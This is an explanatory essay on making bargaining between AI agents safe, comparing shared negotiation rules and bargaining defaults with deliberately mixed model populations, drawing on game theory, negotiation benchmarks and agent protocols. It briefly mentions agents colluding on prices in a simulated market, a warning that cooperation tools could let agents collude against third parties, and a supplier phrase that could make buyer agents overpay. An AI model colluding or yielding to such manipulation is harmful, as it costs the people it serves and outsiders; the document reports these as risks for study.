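# Shared negotiation protocols or diverse models: two ways to make bargaining between AI agents safe

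## Bargaining between AI agents and the two proposals for making it safe

In bargaining between AI agents, software negotiates for both sides. An AI agent here is a program, usually a large language model with access to tools, that carries out a task for someone, whom economists call the principal. The principal states what they want and what they would pay, and the agent makes offers, answers counter-offers and decides when to accept. The two principals may never speak, and their agents may come from different companies. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) takes as its standard case two firms that train negotiators separately and send them into the same market without coordinating beforehand.

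In December 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, set up a small market of this kind among its own staff. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how 69 employees told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to sell and buy. Each then got an agent with a $100 budget. The agents posted listings on Slack, haggled and closed deals without asking their owners for approval. In the one run whose deals were carried out, they struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods, including a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls. The market was a pilot among friendly colleagues, with low stakes.

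A firm with thousands of small suppliers cannot afford to negotiate with each of them, but its AI agent could do so. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, points out that the agent's offers and acceptances then directly set the contract terms, so gains and systematic errors both grow with the number of transactions.

Such a market can go wrong in at least two ways. Two agents can miss a deal that both of their principals would have welcomed. Many agents can also make the same mistake at once, or join forces against everyone else, because they are alike. One proposal addresses missed deals with common negotiation rules and an agreed default for splitting gains. The other addresses the risks of similarity by deliberately keeping a mix of models in the market.

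### Four ways to split $100

Suppose agents for A and B have $100 to divide. A gets one unit of utility (a number for how much an outcome is worth to someone) from each dollar but can use at most $60. B gets half a unit from each dollar and has no limit. If A receives x dollars, A's utility is x up to 60 and stays at 60 beyond that, while B's is (100 − x)/2. Without a deal, both get zero.

What each side gets if no deal is reached is the disagreement point, here zero for both. Any split that gives A something and leaves B something is better for both than that, but A wants to be near $60 and B wants A to be near nothing. This makes it a bargaining problem: several agreements would benefit both sides, and each side prefers a different one. If the agents walk away with nothing, the result is an impasse, a negotiation that ends without a deal although a deal that benefits both sides exists.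 (Walking away is not always an impasse. When a seller's lowest price is above a buyer's highest, no deal is the right result.)

A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one agreement from all the feasible ones. Theorists have proposed many such rules, and four are enough to show the difficulty.

The Nash solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, is the split that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point. Here that product is x(100 − x)/2. Its slope is 50 − x, so it peaks at x = 50, and A gets $50.

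The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get, which is 60 units for A and 50 for B. A's fraction is x/60 and B's is (100 − x)/100. Setting them equal gives 160x = 6,000, so A gets $37.50 and each side gets five-eighths of its maximum.

Under the egalitarian solution the two gains must be equal: x = (100 − x)/2, so 3x = 100 and A gets $33.33.

The utilitarian solution is the split with the largest sum of utilities. Up to A's limit of $60, the sum is 50 + x/2, so each dollar moved from B to A raises it. Beyond that, another dollar adds nothing to A's utility and lowers B's by half a unit, so A gets $60.

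| Rule | A's dollars | B's dollars | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 50.00 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 25.00 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 37.50 | 62.50 | 37.50 | 31.25 |
| Egalitarian | 33.33 | 66.67 | 33.33 | 33.33 |
| Utilitarian | 60.00 | 40.00 | 60.00 | 20.00 |

Each of these answers follows from a respectable principle, and the principles have different properties that matter when someone has to choose a default. The answers differ because A and B differ. If both valued every dollar at one unit and neither had a limit, the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules would all give $50, and the utilitarian sum would be the same for every split. Stastny and colleagues make the general point that a symmetric problem has an even-handed solution compatible with every impartial rule, while asymmetric problems leave room for several reasonable answers. Most real negotiations are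 presumably asymmetric.

If A's developer builds a utilitarian agent and B's developer an egalitarian one, A's agent claims $60 and B's claims $66.67, which add up to $126.67. If neither gives way, both principals get zero, although all four rules would have given A at least $33.33 and B at least $40. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement, a conflict between agents that follow different, individually defensible rules for what a fair agreement is. If the rules are swapped, the conflict disappears, because an egalitarian agent for A and a utilitarian one for B claim only $73.33 between them. Different rules therefore cause conflict when each agent follows the one that favors its own side. Such a pairing is likely if principals have any say in the choice of rule, because each can pick the one that favors them and defend it in good faith.

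Two agents that both accept the Nash solution can still disagree about what B's other offer is worth, and that affects the split. Suppose B has another offer worth 10 units. B's gain from a deal is now (100 − x)/2 − 10, the Nash product becomes x(80 − x)/2, and A's share falls from $50 to $40.

### What two agents can have in common

Agents can share a message format, a procedure, a rule for splitting gains, and the model itself. These layers are separate, and a market can standardize some while varying the others.

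The message format determines how an offer is represented as data and how agents find each other. Common standards already exist. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) covers traffic between agents, and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to its tools. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) reports that over 150 organizations have adopted A2A. It also notes that the two standards "specify transport and discovery, not strategic correctness". The agents for A and B could therefore exchange valid A2A messages and still claim a total of $126.67 out of $100.

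Procedure covers who may offer what and when, the deadline, and what counts as a binding deal. Albayaydh and Zhao write one classical procedure, alternating offers, as a set of constraints on A2A messages. Agents may send offers, counter-offers, acceptances, rejections and disclosures. They take turns in a fixed order, and the exchange has a defined end, which may be no deal. Message format and procedure together make up a negotiation protocol. Project Deal had only a minimal protocol. Its Slack channel looped through the agents at random, and each could post, make an offer or close a deal on its turn. The agents handled everything else in free text.

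A protocol of that kind doesn't determine how the agents split the gains. A shared rule for splitting them does, and the strictest way to share one is to take the decision away from the agents. Cognizant's *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026) describes a demonstration by the IT services company in which ordinary code, with no language model, receives the buyer's secret ceiling and the seller's secret floor. If the floor is above the ceiling, the code returns no agreement. Otherwise it sets the price halfway between the floor and the ceiling (or the list price, if that is lower than the ceiling). For a travel package with a floor of $910 and a ceiling of $1,000, this gives $955. The halfway price is the Nash bargaining solution for two sides with equal bargaining weight who both value money linearly. Because this is a vendor's account of its own demo,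 it is evidence that such an arbiter can be built, but not much more.

A looser alternative to an arbiter is a default bargaining solution, which many agents are built to accept unless both sides agree on something else. At least one large developer seems to be considering something similar. NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, which relays a Financial Times report, says that Anthropic is examining "negotiating norms" for agents whose users have conflicting interests.

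Anthropic ran its staff market four times in parallel, twice with every agent on Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, and twice with each participant's agent having a 50% chance of running on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. One seller's broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was. Across items that sold at least twice, Anthropic estimates that Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Instructions mattered much less, and telling agents to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a follow-up in which agents traded books on behalf of employees in six offices, also found that the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. Both experiments used only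 Claude models, but they suggest that giving one model many different prompts is a poor substitute for having several models.

People who want to standardize bargaining usually want agents to share a message format, a procedure and perhaps a splitting rule, while those who want diversity usually want the agents to run on different models. A market could adopt both proposals in these forms. Cognizant's *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026) sketches such an arrangement, in which a traveler's personal agent and a hotel's agent, possibly built on different frameworks, settle a room price through one shared arbiter.

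The two proposals are not completely separate. A splitting rule can be written into an arbiter's code without changing the models. But if developers train the rule into the models instead, standardizing it also makes the models more alike. An arbiter that handles every trade is also a shared component, so a bug in it would affect every trade, however varied the agents are.

### The case for common rules

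The strongest argument for common rules is that the designer of a marketplace can choose the rules under which agents meet, but not the agents' goals or the companies that trained them. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde reports results from CoopEval, a benchmark in which six language models play one another while only the rules of interaction change. With no mechanism in place, the models averaged 0.072 on a scale where 0 means that everyone takes the selfish option and 1 means that everyone cooperates. The average rose to 0.801 when the models could sign contracts that moved payoffs between them depending on what each one did.

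It does not carry over directly to the $100 case, though. Most of the CoopEval games are social dilemmas, which typically have one obvious cooperative outcome, and the difficulty is giving every player a reason to choose it. A and B have many possible cooperative outcomes and prefer different ones, so they also need the other half of the proposal, the default bargaining solution. If both agents are built to fall back on the Nash solution, each gets $50. B's principal may still think the egalitarian split fairer. B only needs to prefer 25 units to none and expect A's agent to accept the same default.

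This proposal aims to prevent impasse, but it risks applying one questionable choice everywhere. A principal in B's position gets $50 under the Nash solution and $62.50 under Kalai-Smorodinsky, so if a market settles on Nash, such principals get $12.50 less in every deal of this kind, and they may have no rival market to go to. Tewolde warns that agents might also use better tools for cooperation to collude at the expense of third parties, and that a high cooperation score therefore does not prove safety.

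### The case for mixed models

The argument for diversity starts from the model population, which is the set of AI models in use in a market and the share that each holds. A monoculture is a population in which one model, or several near-identical ones, makes most of the decisions. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents with the same model and similar context tend to act alike even when they have many options, so a bad decision by one is probably a bad decision by many. It also describes agents that colluded on prices in a simulated market. In a procurement market that runs on one model, a supplier who finds a phrase that makes one buyer's agent overpay can use it against every buyer. With several unrelated models, the average loss might be no smaller, but one discovery is much less likely to cause heavy losses for every buyer at the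 same time.

The concentration index H is a simple measure of how close a market is to monoculture. It is the sum of the squared market shares of the models in use. Five models with a fifth of the market each give H = 5 × 0.2² = 0.2. If one model holds 60% and the others 10% each, H doubles to 0.4, even though there are still five models. H is also the chance that two randomly matched agents run the same model. The all-Opus runs of Project Deal had H = 1 and the mixed runs about 0.5. H doesn't account for similarity between models, so Opus and Haiku count as no more alike than any other pair, even though they come from the same developer.

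Diversity is unlikely to last without enforcement. In the mixed runs of Project Deal, participants with an Opus agent completed about two more deals on average than those with a Haiku agent, so anyone free to choose would have chosen Opus, and H would have climbed back toward 1. The proposal is therefore enforced diversity, a rule or policy that keeps any one model or model family from dominating the population. It is meant to prevent correlated failure, in which many agents make errors at the same time because of a shared cause, and any collusion that arises because the agents are similar.

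Diversity has drawbacks in individual negotiations, where some people have to use a weaker model. In Project Deal, the average price was $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent and $18.63 when it sold to another Opus agent. Anthropic found that the people with weaker agents did not notice their disadvantage. Diversity also makes cross-play, in which a model negotiates with a different or separately trained one, more common. When H is 0.2, four out of five random pairings are cross-play. The fifth is self-play, in which a model negotiates with a copy of itself. Lowering H therefore adds negotiations in which the two developers may have built in different ideas of a fair split.

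## How separately built negotiators end in impasse

In the $100 example, A's utilitarian agent claims $60 and B's egalitarian agent claims $66.67. The deal would still go through if either agent read the other's offer and accepted what was left, so explaining an impasse requires explaining why neither does.

### Claims made before the meeting

The simplest model of such a standoff is the Nash demand game. Two players each name a share of a pot without seeing the other's choice. If the shares add up to no more than the pot, each player receives what it named, and otherwise both receive nothing. A developer who trains a view of fairness into an agent, or a principal who writes one into the prompt, is in much the same position, because they choose the claim before they know which agent theirs will meet.

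Suppose that each side can field either a utilitarian or an egalitarian agent. The table gives the resulting utilities, A's first.

| | B claims $66.67 | B claims $40 |
|---|---|---|
| A claims $60 | 0 and 0 | 60 and 20 |
| A claims $33.33 | 33.33 and 33.33 | 33.33 and 20 |

A does best to claim $33.33 if B is certain to claim $66.67, and $60 if B is certain to claim $40. Both pairs of claims are equilibria, meaning neither side gains by changing its claim alone, and neither wastes any money. But the two developers have to expect the same equilibrium, and they prefer different ones.

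Without a shared expectation, each developer has to guess what kind of agent the other side will build. A's developer gets 33.33 units for certain from a modest agent, or 60 units from a demanding one, but only if B's agent is modest. The demanding agent is the better choice as long as the chance of meeting a demanding opponent is below 44%. The threshold for B's developer is 40%. In a market with many developers on each side, the mix of agents can settle with 40% of A's side and 44% of B's side making the high claim. Two demanding agents then meet in about 18% of negotiations (0.40 × 0.44), and those talks fail. In another third, two modest agents meet and leave $26.67 unclaimed. About half of all negotiations therefore waste money, although no developer could do better by building a different agent.

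Real negotiations usually last several rounds, so agents can hear each other's claims and back down to avoid an impasse. But an agent known for backing down invites opponents to claim more, which gives developers a reason to build agents that hold firm.

### Learning agents with different ideas of fairness

Stastny and colleagues proposed this account of how bargaining fails between separately trained agents, and they tested it on a game even smaller than the $100 example. Two players each choose B or S. If both choose B, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose S, each gets 2. If they choose differently, both get zero.

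The utilitarian rule picks B because its payoffs sum to 5, compared with 4 for S. The egalitarian rule picks S because the worse-off player gets 2, compared with 1 under B. The Nash rule picks a third option, in which the players choose between B and S by tossing a coin that both can see. The coin toss gives them 3 and 1.5 on average, and the product of those payoffs is 4.5, compared with 4 for either B or S alone.

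A developer who wants to appear fair can't ask for an outcome that no impartial rule would select. For example, if the two options gave the players (15, 10) and (1, 11), the second player would prefer the latter, but no rule that treats the players impartially would select it. Developers can still disagree over outcomes that someone could honestly defend.

The small game also removes any motive to cheat. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player can gain by betraying a cooperative partner, but here a mismatch leaves both players with nothing. A failure between competent players therefore has to come from disagreement or uncertainty about which deal to make.

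The agents were reinforcement learners, programs that learn by trial and error from numerical rewards. One of the two training methods was a version of tit-for-tat. Each agent learned a cooperative policy that maximized a chosen welfare function, a formula that scores an outcome for both players together. It also learned a punishment policy that lowers the partner's reward, which it used when the partner seemed to defect. Some agents had a utilitarian welfare function, which adds up the two players' rewards. Others had an inequality-averse one, which subtracts a penalty from that total for gaps between the players' rewards.

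Agents played against partners they had trained with (self-play) and against agents from separate training runs (cross-play). In two social dilemmas with a single cooperative outcome, the agents usually still cooperated in cross-play. In two asymmetric bargaining games, they did slightly worse in cross-play than in self-play when they shared a welfare function, and much worse when they did not.

One of those bargaining games shows how the loss arises. Two players move around a grid and collect coins. Some coins give a reward only if both players step on them together, and one player gets more from these than the other. Each player can also collect certain coins alone. The total reward is highest when the players take only the joint coins. An inequality-averse policy sometimes lets the player who gains less from the joint coins take a solo coin as compensation.

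Scores in this game run from 0 for a breakdown to 1 for the best outcome under either welfare function. Separately trained utilitarian agents scored 0.82 with each other, and inequality-averse ones scored 0.95. A utilitarian agent paired with an inequality-averse one scored either 0.12 or 0.92, depending on which agent played which role.

The low score arose because the tit-for-tat agents punished partners who were pursuing an impartial goal. Stastny and colleagues observed that the agents classed some of these partners' moves as defection. The high score fits the $100 example, where swapping the rules removes the conflict. If the player who profits most from the joint coins is willing to compensate the other, and the other never takes compensation, nothing triggers a punishment. This explanation is inferred from the rules of the game, and the experiment did not test it separately.

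The second training method used no explicit welfare function. Its agents took into account how their own updates would change what their partner learned. In the game with payoffs (4, 1) and (2, 2), separate runs of the algorithm settled on different outcomes, and agents from different runs then failed to coordinate. So two training runs of the same code can produce an impasse, even without two companies that disagree about what is fair.

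A negotiator gains nothing by holding firm once its partner is committed. Stastny and colleagues show that when two incompatible policies meet, and each belongs to an equilibrium, each player gets at most the smaller of its payoffs under the two rules. In the small game, that limit is 2 for the first player and 1 for the second, though in practice a mismatch gives both zero. The first player would have done at least as well by accepting S, and the second by accepting B, but each could have known this only after learning what the other was going to do.

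These learners knew each other's rewards exactly and could not use language to object or explain. Agents that could switch between welfare functions did much better, though a stubborn partner could exploit them. The experiments show that the mechanism can operate, but not how often it does so between language models, which can discuss an offer and change their minds.

### Do different language models deadlock more often?

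Researchers have paired language models from different developers in several bargaining tasks, and the results conflict.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* reports that 98.9% of its 9,840 negotiations ended in agreement. The experiment used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The buyer knew the demand for a product, the seller did not, and they took turns proposing a quantity and a payment. The prompts disclosed the payoff formulas and the penalty for delay but gave no advice on what to offer. Some negotiations paired a model with its own copy, some paired flagship models from different providers, and some paired stronger and weaker models from one provider. Only about 108 negotiations failed, so deadlock between models from different providers cannot have been common unless few negotiations paired them.

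However, a high rate of agreement can hide bad deals. Models in the weakest tier accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and none for the flagships. The talks were also slow, averaging 2.98 rounds against a theoretical benchmark of 1.25. At the discount rates in the prompts, the delay used up 21–34% of the achievable surplus.

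*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) reports some evidence that similar models agree more readily. In its benchmark, a buyer and a seller haggle over goods such as cameras and drones. In most of the markets the agents may deceive each other, and either can walk away. With models of the GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 generation, deal rates were generally higher within a model family, except for GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o closed more deals with other GPT models in four of five markets, and both Gemini models closed more with Gemini partners in every market. Oh and colleagues suggest that shared architecture or training may lead to compatible negotiating styles.

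Later models in the same benchmark show hardly any such gap. When DeepSeek-v3.2 sold single products, a DeepSeek-v3.2 buyer reached a deal in 100% of cases, GPT-5.1 in 99.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 99.8%. The small open model gpt-oss-20b reached a deal with the same seller in 89.3% of cases. The comparison used only one selling model, but it suggests that a buyer's capability now matters more than whether it is related to the seller.

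Another experiment found an advantage for mixed pairs, in a task much closer to the Nash demand game. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), two agents share a pool of resources, and each has private projects that need particular mixes of those resources. In each of four rounds, the agents send up to five messages each and then submit their purchases simultaneously. If they request more of any resource than the pool contains, both score zero for that round. In a preliminary test, every model could find the best joint plan on its own when it saw all the information, so the failures in the game come from the interaction.

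The researchers varied how far the two agents' goals conflict, measured by the best possible joint reward divided by the sum of what each agent could earn if it had the pool to itself. A value of 1 means both agents can get everything they want, while at 0.5 they can get only half of that sum between them.

Under strong conflict, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini together achieved 79.8% of the best joint reward, while two copies of GPT-5 mini achieved 68.2% and two copies of Sonnet 63.7%. The mixed pair asked for too much in 10.6% of rounds, compared with 22.7% and 30.0% for the same-model pairs. The mixed pair also achieved more of the best joint reward when the goals were fully aligned, with 97.9% against 94.0% and 91.1%.

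Pairs that included the weaker Qwen 3.5 Flash, by contrast, fell below the stronger partner's self-play result as the goals became more aligned. That is a harsh standard, because a weak model also performs badly with its own copy. In a market where both models will be used anyway, the average of their self-play results is a more useful comparison. The table gives the joint reward as a percentage of the best possible, with that average in brackets.

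| Mixed pair | Strong conflict (0.5) | Some conflict (0.8) | Aligned goals (1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini | 79.8 (66.0) | 89.7 (82.5) | 97.9 (92.6) |
| GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 | 74.0 (62.5) | 77.4 (73.4) | 87.4 (85.1) |
| Qwen 3.5 and Sonnet 4.5 | 63.8 (60.3) | 74.1 (70.3) | 85.1 (83.6) |

The mixed pairs did better in all nine comparisons, most clearly where the conflict was strongest. Yao and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that behavioral diversity helps when goals clash. Under strong conflict, the benefit seems to come from fewer collisions, since the plans were no better. Sonnet and GPT-5 mini reached the best joint plan in 34.4% of those rounds, compared with 38.4% for two copies of GPT-5 mini. Perhaps two copies tend to go for the same resource at the same time, but the experiment did not isolate the cause. It also covered only three models, with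 about 160 rounds per figure.

### Rigid claims and blind choices

Two other experiments on these benchmarks give more direct evidence about the mechanism, because they change how the agents bargain but keep the models the same.

Yao and colleagues also ran self-play games without any messages. Under strong conflict, the agents asked for too much in about 78% of rounds, compared with about 30% when they could talk. Running the same model on both sides was therefore a poor substitute for communication. This is what one would expect from the Nash demand game, since the agents had to commit to their demands without knowing each other's.

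In the haggling benchmark, some buyers followed a fixed price schedule, opening at half their budget and rising in equal steps to the full amount whatever the seller did. When DeepSeek-v3.2 was the seller, a buyer running the same model closed every deal if it chose its own offers, but only 12.2% on the schedule. The rate fell from 99.6% to 50.4% with GPT-5.1 as the buyer, and from 99.8% to 67.1% with Sonnet 4.5. Oh and colleagues report that this seller tended to break off talks early when the buyer did not adapt. The lowest deal rate was between two copies of the same model, so rigidity can cause an impasse even when the models are identical.

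Rigidity was sometimes profitable, too. With failed talks counted as zero, Sonnet's average profit per attempt rose from $6.10 to $40.60 on the fixed schedule and GPT-5.1's rose from $22.50 to $25.10, while DeepSeek's fell from $14.40 to $6.30. A principal who cared only about profit would have chosen the rigid buyer for two of the three models, even though it lost a third to a half of the available deals. This is the same gamble as in the $100 example. If sellers' principals made the same choice, two rigid agents would often meet, and the profits from rigidity would probably shrink.

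These results help to explain why the studies disagree about mixed pairs. In the supply-chain task, conceding was easier because agents could trade offers for several rounds, delay was penalized, and both sides saw the same payoff formulas. The haggling task allowed bluffing and let either agent end the talks alone, so a clash of styles could prevent a deal, at least for the older models. In the resource task, a single misunderstanding about the final purchases made both sides lose the whole round, so it helped to have a partner that didn't want the same thing.

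Stastny and colleagues gave their learners opposing rules of fairness, but none of these experiments did the same with two language models. The resource task is also balanced by design, since its best joint plans can favor either agent equally. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how likely a committed utilitarian and a committed egalitarian are to reach an impasse. They do suggest that current models seldom have such commitments unless they are given them. One of the main failures Yao and colleagues saw was a habit of splitting things equally even when another division would earn more in total. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* cites work by Kirshner and colleagues that found language-model agents more willing to agree than people are. Both tendencies would hide normative disagreement, and they could fade if developers start to compete on how hard their agents bargain.

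### Who gives way

When two models with different habits reach a deal, at least one of them has departed from its usual terms. In the supply-chain experiment, the buyer's share of the surplus, the total gain from trade, was 40% on average among copies of OpenAI models, 50% among Google's models, and 70% among Alibaba's Qwen models. An OpenAI seller therefore usually keeps about 60%, and a Qwen buyer usually gets about 70%. If both insisted on their usual shares, they would claim 130% of the surplus, a slightly worse clash than in the $100 example. Since nearly all negotiations ended in agreement, these shares can't have been firm commitments.

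When flagship models from different providers bargained, swapping which one sold and which one bought changed the split of the surplus by 7 to 18 percentage points. Gemini got 67% as a buyer and 48% as a seller. Qwen's flagship, though highly capable, got only 27% as a seller, the lowest share of any cross-provider seller. Within one family, the stronger model did better than the weaker one in the same role. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% and a GPT-5 mini buyer got 35.2%. The stronger Claude model also got better prices in Anthropic's staff market, but the supply-chain results suggest that such an advantage may not hold against another company's model.

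Both effects are small compared with the effect of the two sides' stated patience. The prompts specified how much each agent would lose from delay, and in a breakdown of the factors that the experiment varied, these figures explained 90% of the variation in how the agents split the surplus. Public facts about the situation apparently led agents from different providers to similar divisions, which may be another reason their different habits rarely caused an impasse.

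In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 language models from seven developers in 38 games, including the Nash demand game, and had 16 of the models play against one another. In each round of the demand game, two players simultaneously claimed shares of 100 tokens. Anthropic's models claimed 32–41% of the tokens, and OpenAI's newest models claimed more. In matches between different models, average claims ranged from 32% to 51%.

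Two claims at the top of that range add up to 102% of the pot, which is slightly too much. Almost any other combination fits, so the averages suggest that the typical loss in this game is unclaimed money. Two Anthropic models that each claim 32–41% leave between 18% and 36% of the pot unclaimed. Individual rounds may still have ended in conflict, because averages don't show the occasional high claim. The pot is also symmetric, so the models had little to disagree about.

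A model's claims in this game were unrelated to how cooperative it was elsewhere. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and they changed sharply between generations. Over successive versions, the rate fell from 50.3% to 1.5% among OpenAI's smaller models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% in Google's Flash line. Affonso did not track bargaining claims across versions in the same way, but shifts this large are a reason to retest which models bargain well together whenever one of them is updated.

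Agents can also avoid impasse through an arbitrary convention. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, tested four older open models on the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players want to attend the same event, but one prefers the opera and the other prefers football. Each model played 50 rounds against a copy of itself. When the prompt asked only for an action, three of the four models coordinated on the opera in essentially every round. The first player preferred this outcome, but the second player's prompt made clear that it preferred football.

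When both negotiators share such a habit, it works like a default bargaining solution. It avoids impasse but gives the better outcome to whoever is in the first seat. (The opera was also the first option listed, so the models may have favored whatever came first.) In the $100 example, the habit would give A $60 only because A comes before B.

The convention weakened when the models reasoned step by step before choosing, and the second player began to pick football. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos measure the distance between the players' choice frequencies and the nearest equilibrium. Reasoning raised this distance from 0.03 to 0.39 for Llama-3-8B and from 0 to 0.14 for Llama-3-70B, but lowered it from 0.30 to 0.03 for Qwen2.5-32B, the only model that had coordinated poorly without reasoning.

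## What a common negotiation protocol fixes and what it leaves open

Some failures in these experiments, such as the misunderstandings about final purchases in the resource task, were unrelated to fairness. A common negotiation protocol can prevent many failures of this kind, but it cannot settle what a fair share is or make agents reveal what a deal is worth to them.

### From the first message to a binding deal

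Two classic procedures for automated negotiation are older than language models. The contract net, which the computer scientist Reid Smith published in 1980, helps an agent find a partner among many. Alternating offers, which the economist Ariel Rubinstein analyzed in 1982, lets two partners settle the terms. A purchasing agent that needs 500 pumps could use the contract net first and then alternating offers.

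The protocol begins with an announcement that describes the job, who may bid, what a bid must contain and when bidding closes. In free text, a bid of "500 at 40" could mean 500 pumps at $40 or €40 each, or 500 pumps delivered in 40 days. A form with separate fields for price, currency, quantity and delivery date prevents that misreading, because software can return an incomplete bid instead of guessing. Two firms can still disagree about whether "delivered" includes unloading.

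The buyer's agent needs the closing time to know when to stop waiting, because it can't otherwise tell a slow supplier from an uninterested one. A supplier that hasn't replied by then counts as having refused.

The agent then awards the job to the best bidder. In a later version of the contract net, which the standards group FIPA published, bids are binding and the buyer also notifies the losers. The winner can't claim afterwards that its bid was only an estimate, and the losers know they can sell their pumps elsewhere.

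The two sides may still want to bargain over the price. Under alternating offers, one side proposes terms, and the other either accepts them or rejects them and makes the next proposal. Only one offer is open at a time, so offers can't cross. Without turns, the buyer might offer $42 per pump just as the supplier offers $45, and each might accept the offer it receives. Both would then believe they had a deal, but the buyer would have accepted $45 and the supplier $42.

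Acceptance needs its own rule, because "sounds good, let's go ahead" may refer to the latest price or to an earlier one. Under a strict rule, a valid acceptance cites the offer's number, arrives before the offer expires and changes none of its terms. Any other reply is a rejection or a counter-offer. If both agents sign the record, neither principal can easily dispute what the agents agreed.

The deadline can change the split a great deal, even though these rules look neutral. Suppose two perfectly rational agents take turns proposing how to split $100, and the pot shrinks by 10% with each new round. If the deadline allows only one offer, whoever makes it can keep nearly everything. If it allows two, the second proposer could keep the remaining $90, so the first has to offer $90 and keeps $10. If it allows three, the first proposer also makes the last offer and could keep $81 in that round.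 The second proposer would therefore have to offer $81 of its $90 and keep only $9, so the first can offer $9 at the start and keep $91. Rubinstein showed that with no deadline, the first proposer gets about $52.63.

Language models don't reason this strictly, but the cost of delay also strongly affected how they split the surplus in the supply-chain experiment. Whoever sets the timing and order of offers probably also shifts money from one side to the other.

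### What the current standards specify

The agent industry now has common standards for messages, identity and payment. The stable version of Google's Agent2Agent protocol, frozen on March 12, 2026, standardizes four things (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). An agent card is a file that describes who an agent is, what it can do and how to reach it. A task is a unit of work with an identity and a history, a message carries text or data, and an artifact is what a task produces. A task ends as completed, failed, canceled or rejected, and an agent that writes to a finished task gets an error.

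This gives a negotiation a defined end, but "completed" only means that an agent has finished its work, not that the two principals have a deal.

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* includes negotiation among its goals, but the agents negotiate "interaction modalities", such as whether to exchange text, files or structured data. Its core operations let agents send messages, follow or cancel tasks, and read agent cards, but none makes or accepts an offer. Agents can send an offer as structured data inside a message. The specification also allows extensions, so developers could add a bargaining procedure such as the one Albayaydh and Zhao wrote, though both companies would have to choose the same one.

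Payment standards cover the step after bargaining. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed digital documents called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent buys, and a payment mandate covers how it pays. According to Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops authentication standards, each mandate starts open, with the user's goals and limits, such as a budget. Once there is a final checkout, the mandate closes and authorizes one specific amount.

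The *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes how the two sides can use these mandates as evidence in a dispute, so AP2 removes much of the doubt about who authorized what. AP2 leaves the details of commerce to a separate protocol. The *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)* overview says the checkout mandate refers to purchase details "negotiated between the agent and the merchant", and AP2 takes those details as given. If a merchant's agent could read the budget in an open mandate, the buyer would reveal its highest price before bargaining began.

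The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) is one such commerce protocol. Google describes it as an open standard for the whole shopping process, and the trade publication PPC Land reports that the specification had reached version 2026-08-25 by September 2026. Shopify's *Universal Commerce Protocol* page uses "dynamic negotiation" to mean, again, matching capabilities. The merchant and the agent each declare which functions and payment services they support, such as checkout, fulfillment and Google Pay, and the protocol finds the overlap.

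Standards bodies have taken over some of this work. Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* presents the transfer of AP2 as a way to keep it independent of any one platform. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* reports that the alliance announced two technical groups on April 28, 2026, one for authentication and one for payments. The groups are meant to define how agents authenticate users, verify what users intend and carry out transactions.

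Judging by their published descriptions, none of these standards specifies how two agents bargain or divide the gains. A shared message format is still useful, including to people who want diverse models. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) notes that open standards could make it easier to mix agents from different providers. Agent2Agent doesn't require agents to know how each other work internally, so a firm can replace its agent's model without rebuilding its connection to every supplier.

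### What changing the rules achieved in CoopEval

The most direct evidence that rules can change the behavior of language models comes from *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark that Tewolde summarized. It covers more than 50,000 decisions by six models, counting Gemini 3 Flash twice because it played both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The others were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and a small Qwen model. Every prompt told the model to maximize its own points.

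The scores below again run from 0 (everyone selfish) to 1 (everyone cooperative). The last column shows the result after a simulation in which better-scoring models gradually gained market share.

| Mechanism | What it adds to the game | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing; one round of play | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | More rounds with the same partner | 0.587 | 0.992 |
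| Reputation, short record | New partners, with their recent actions visible | 0.321 | not measured |
| Reputation, long record | The same, plus the records of past partners | 0.227 | not measured |
| Mediation | A third party that can choose for the players | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | Payments that depend on what each player does | 0.801 | 0.999 |

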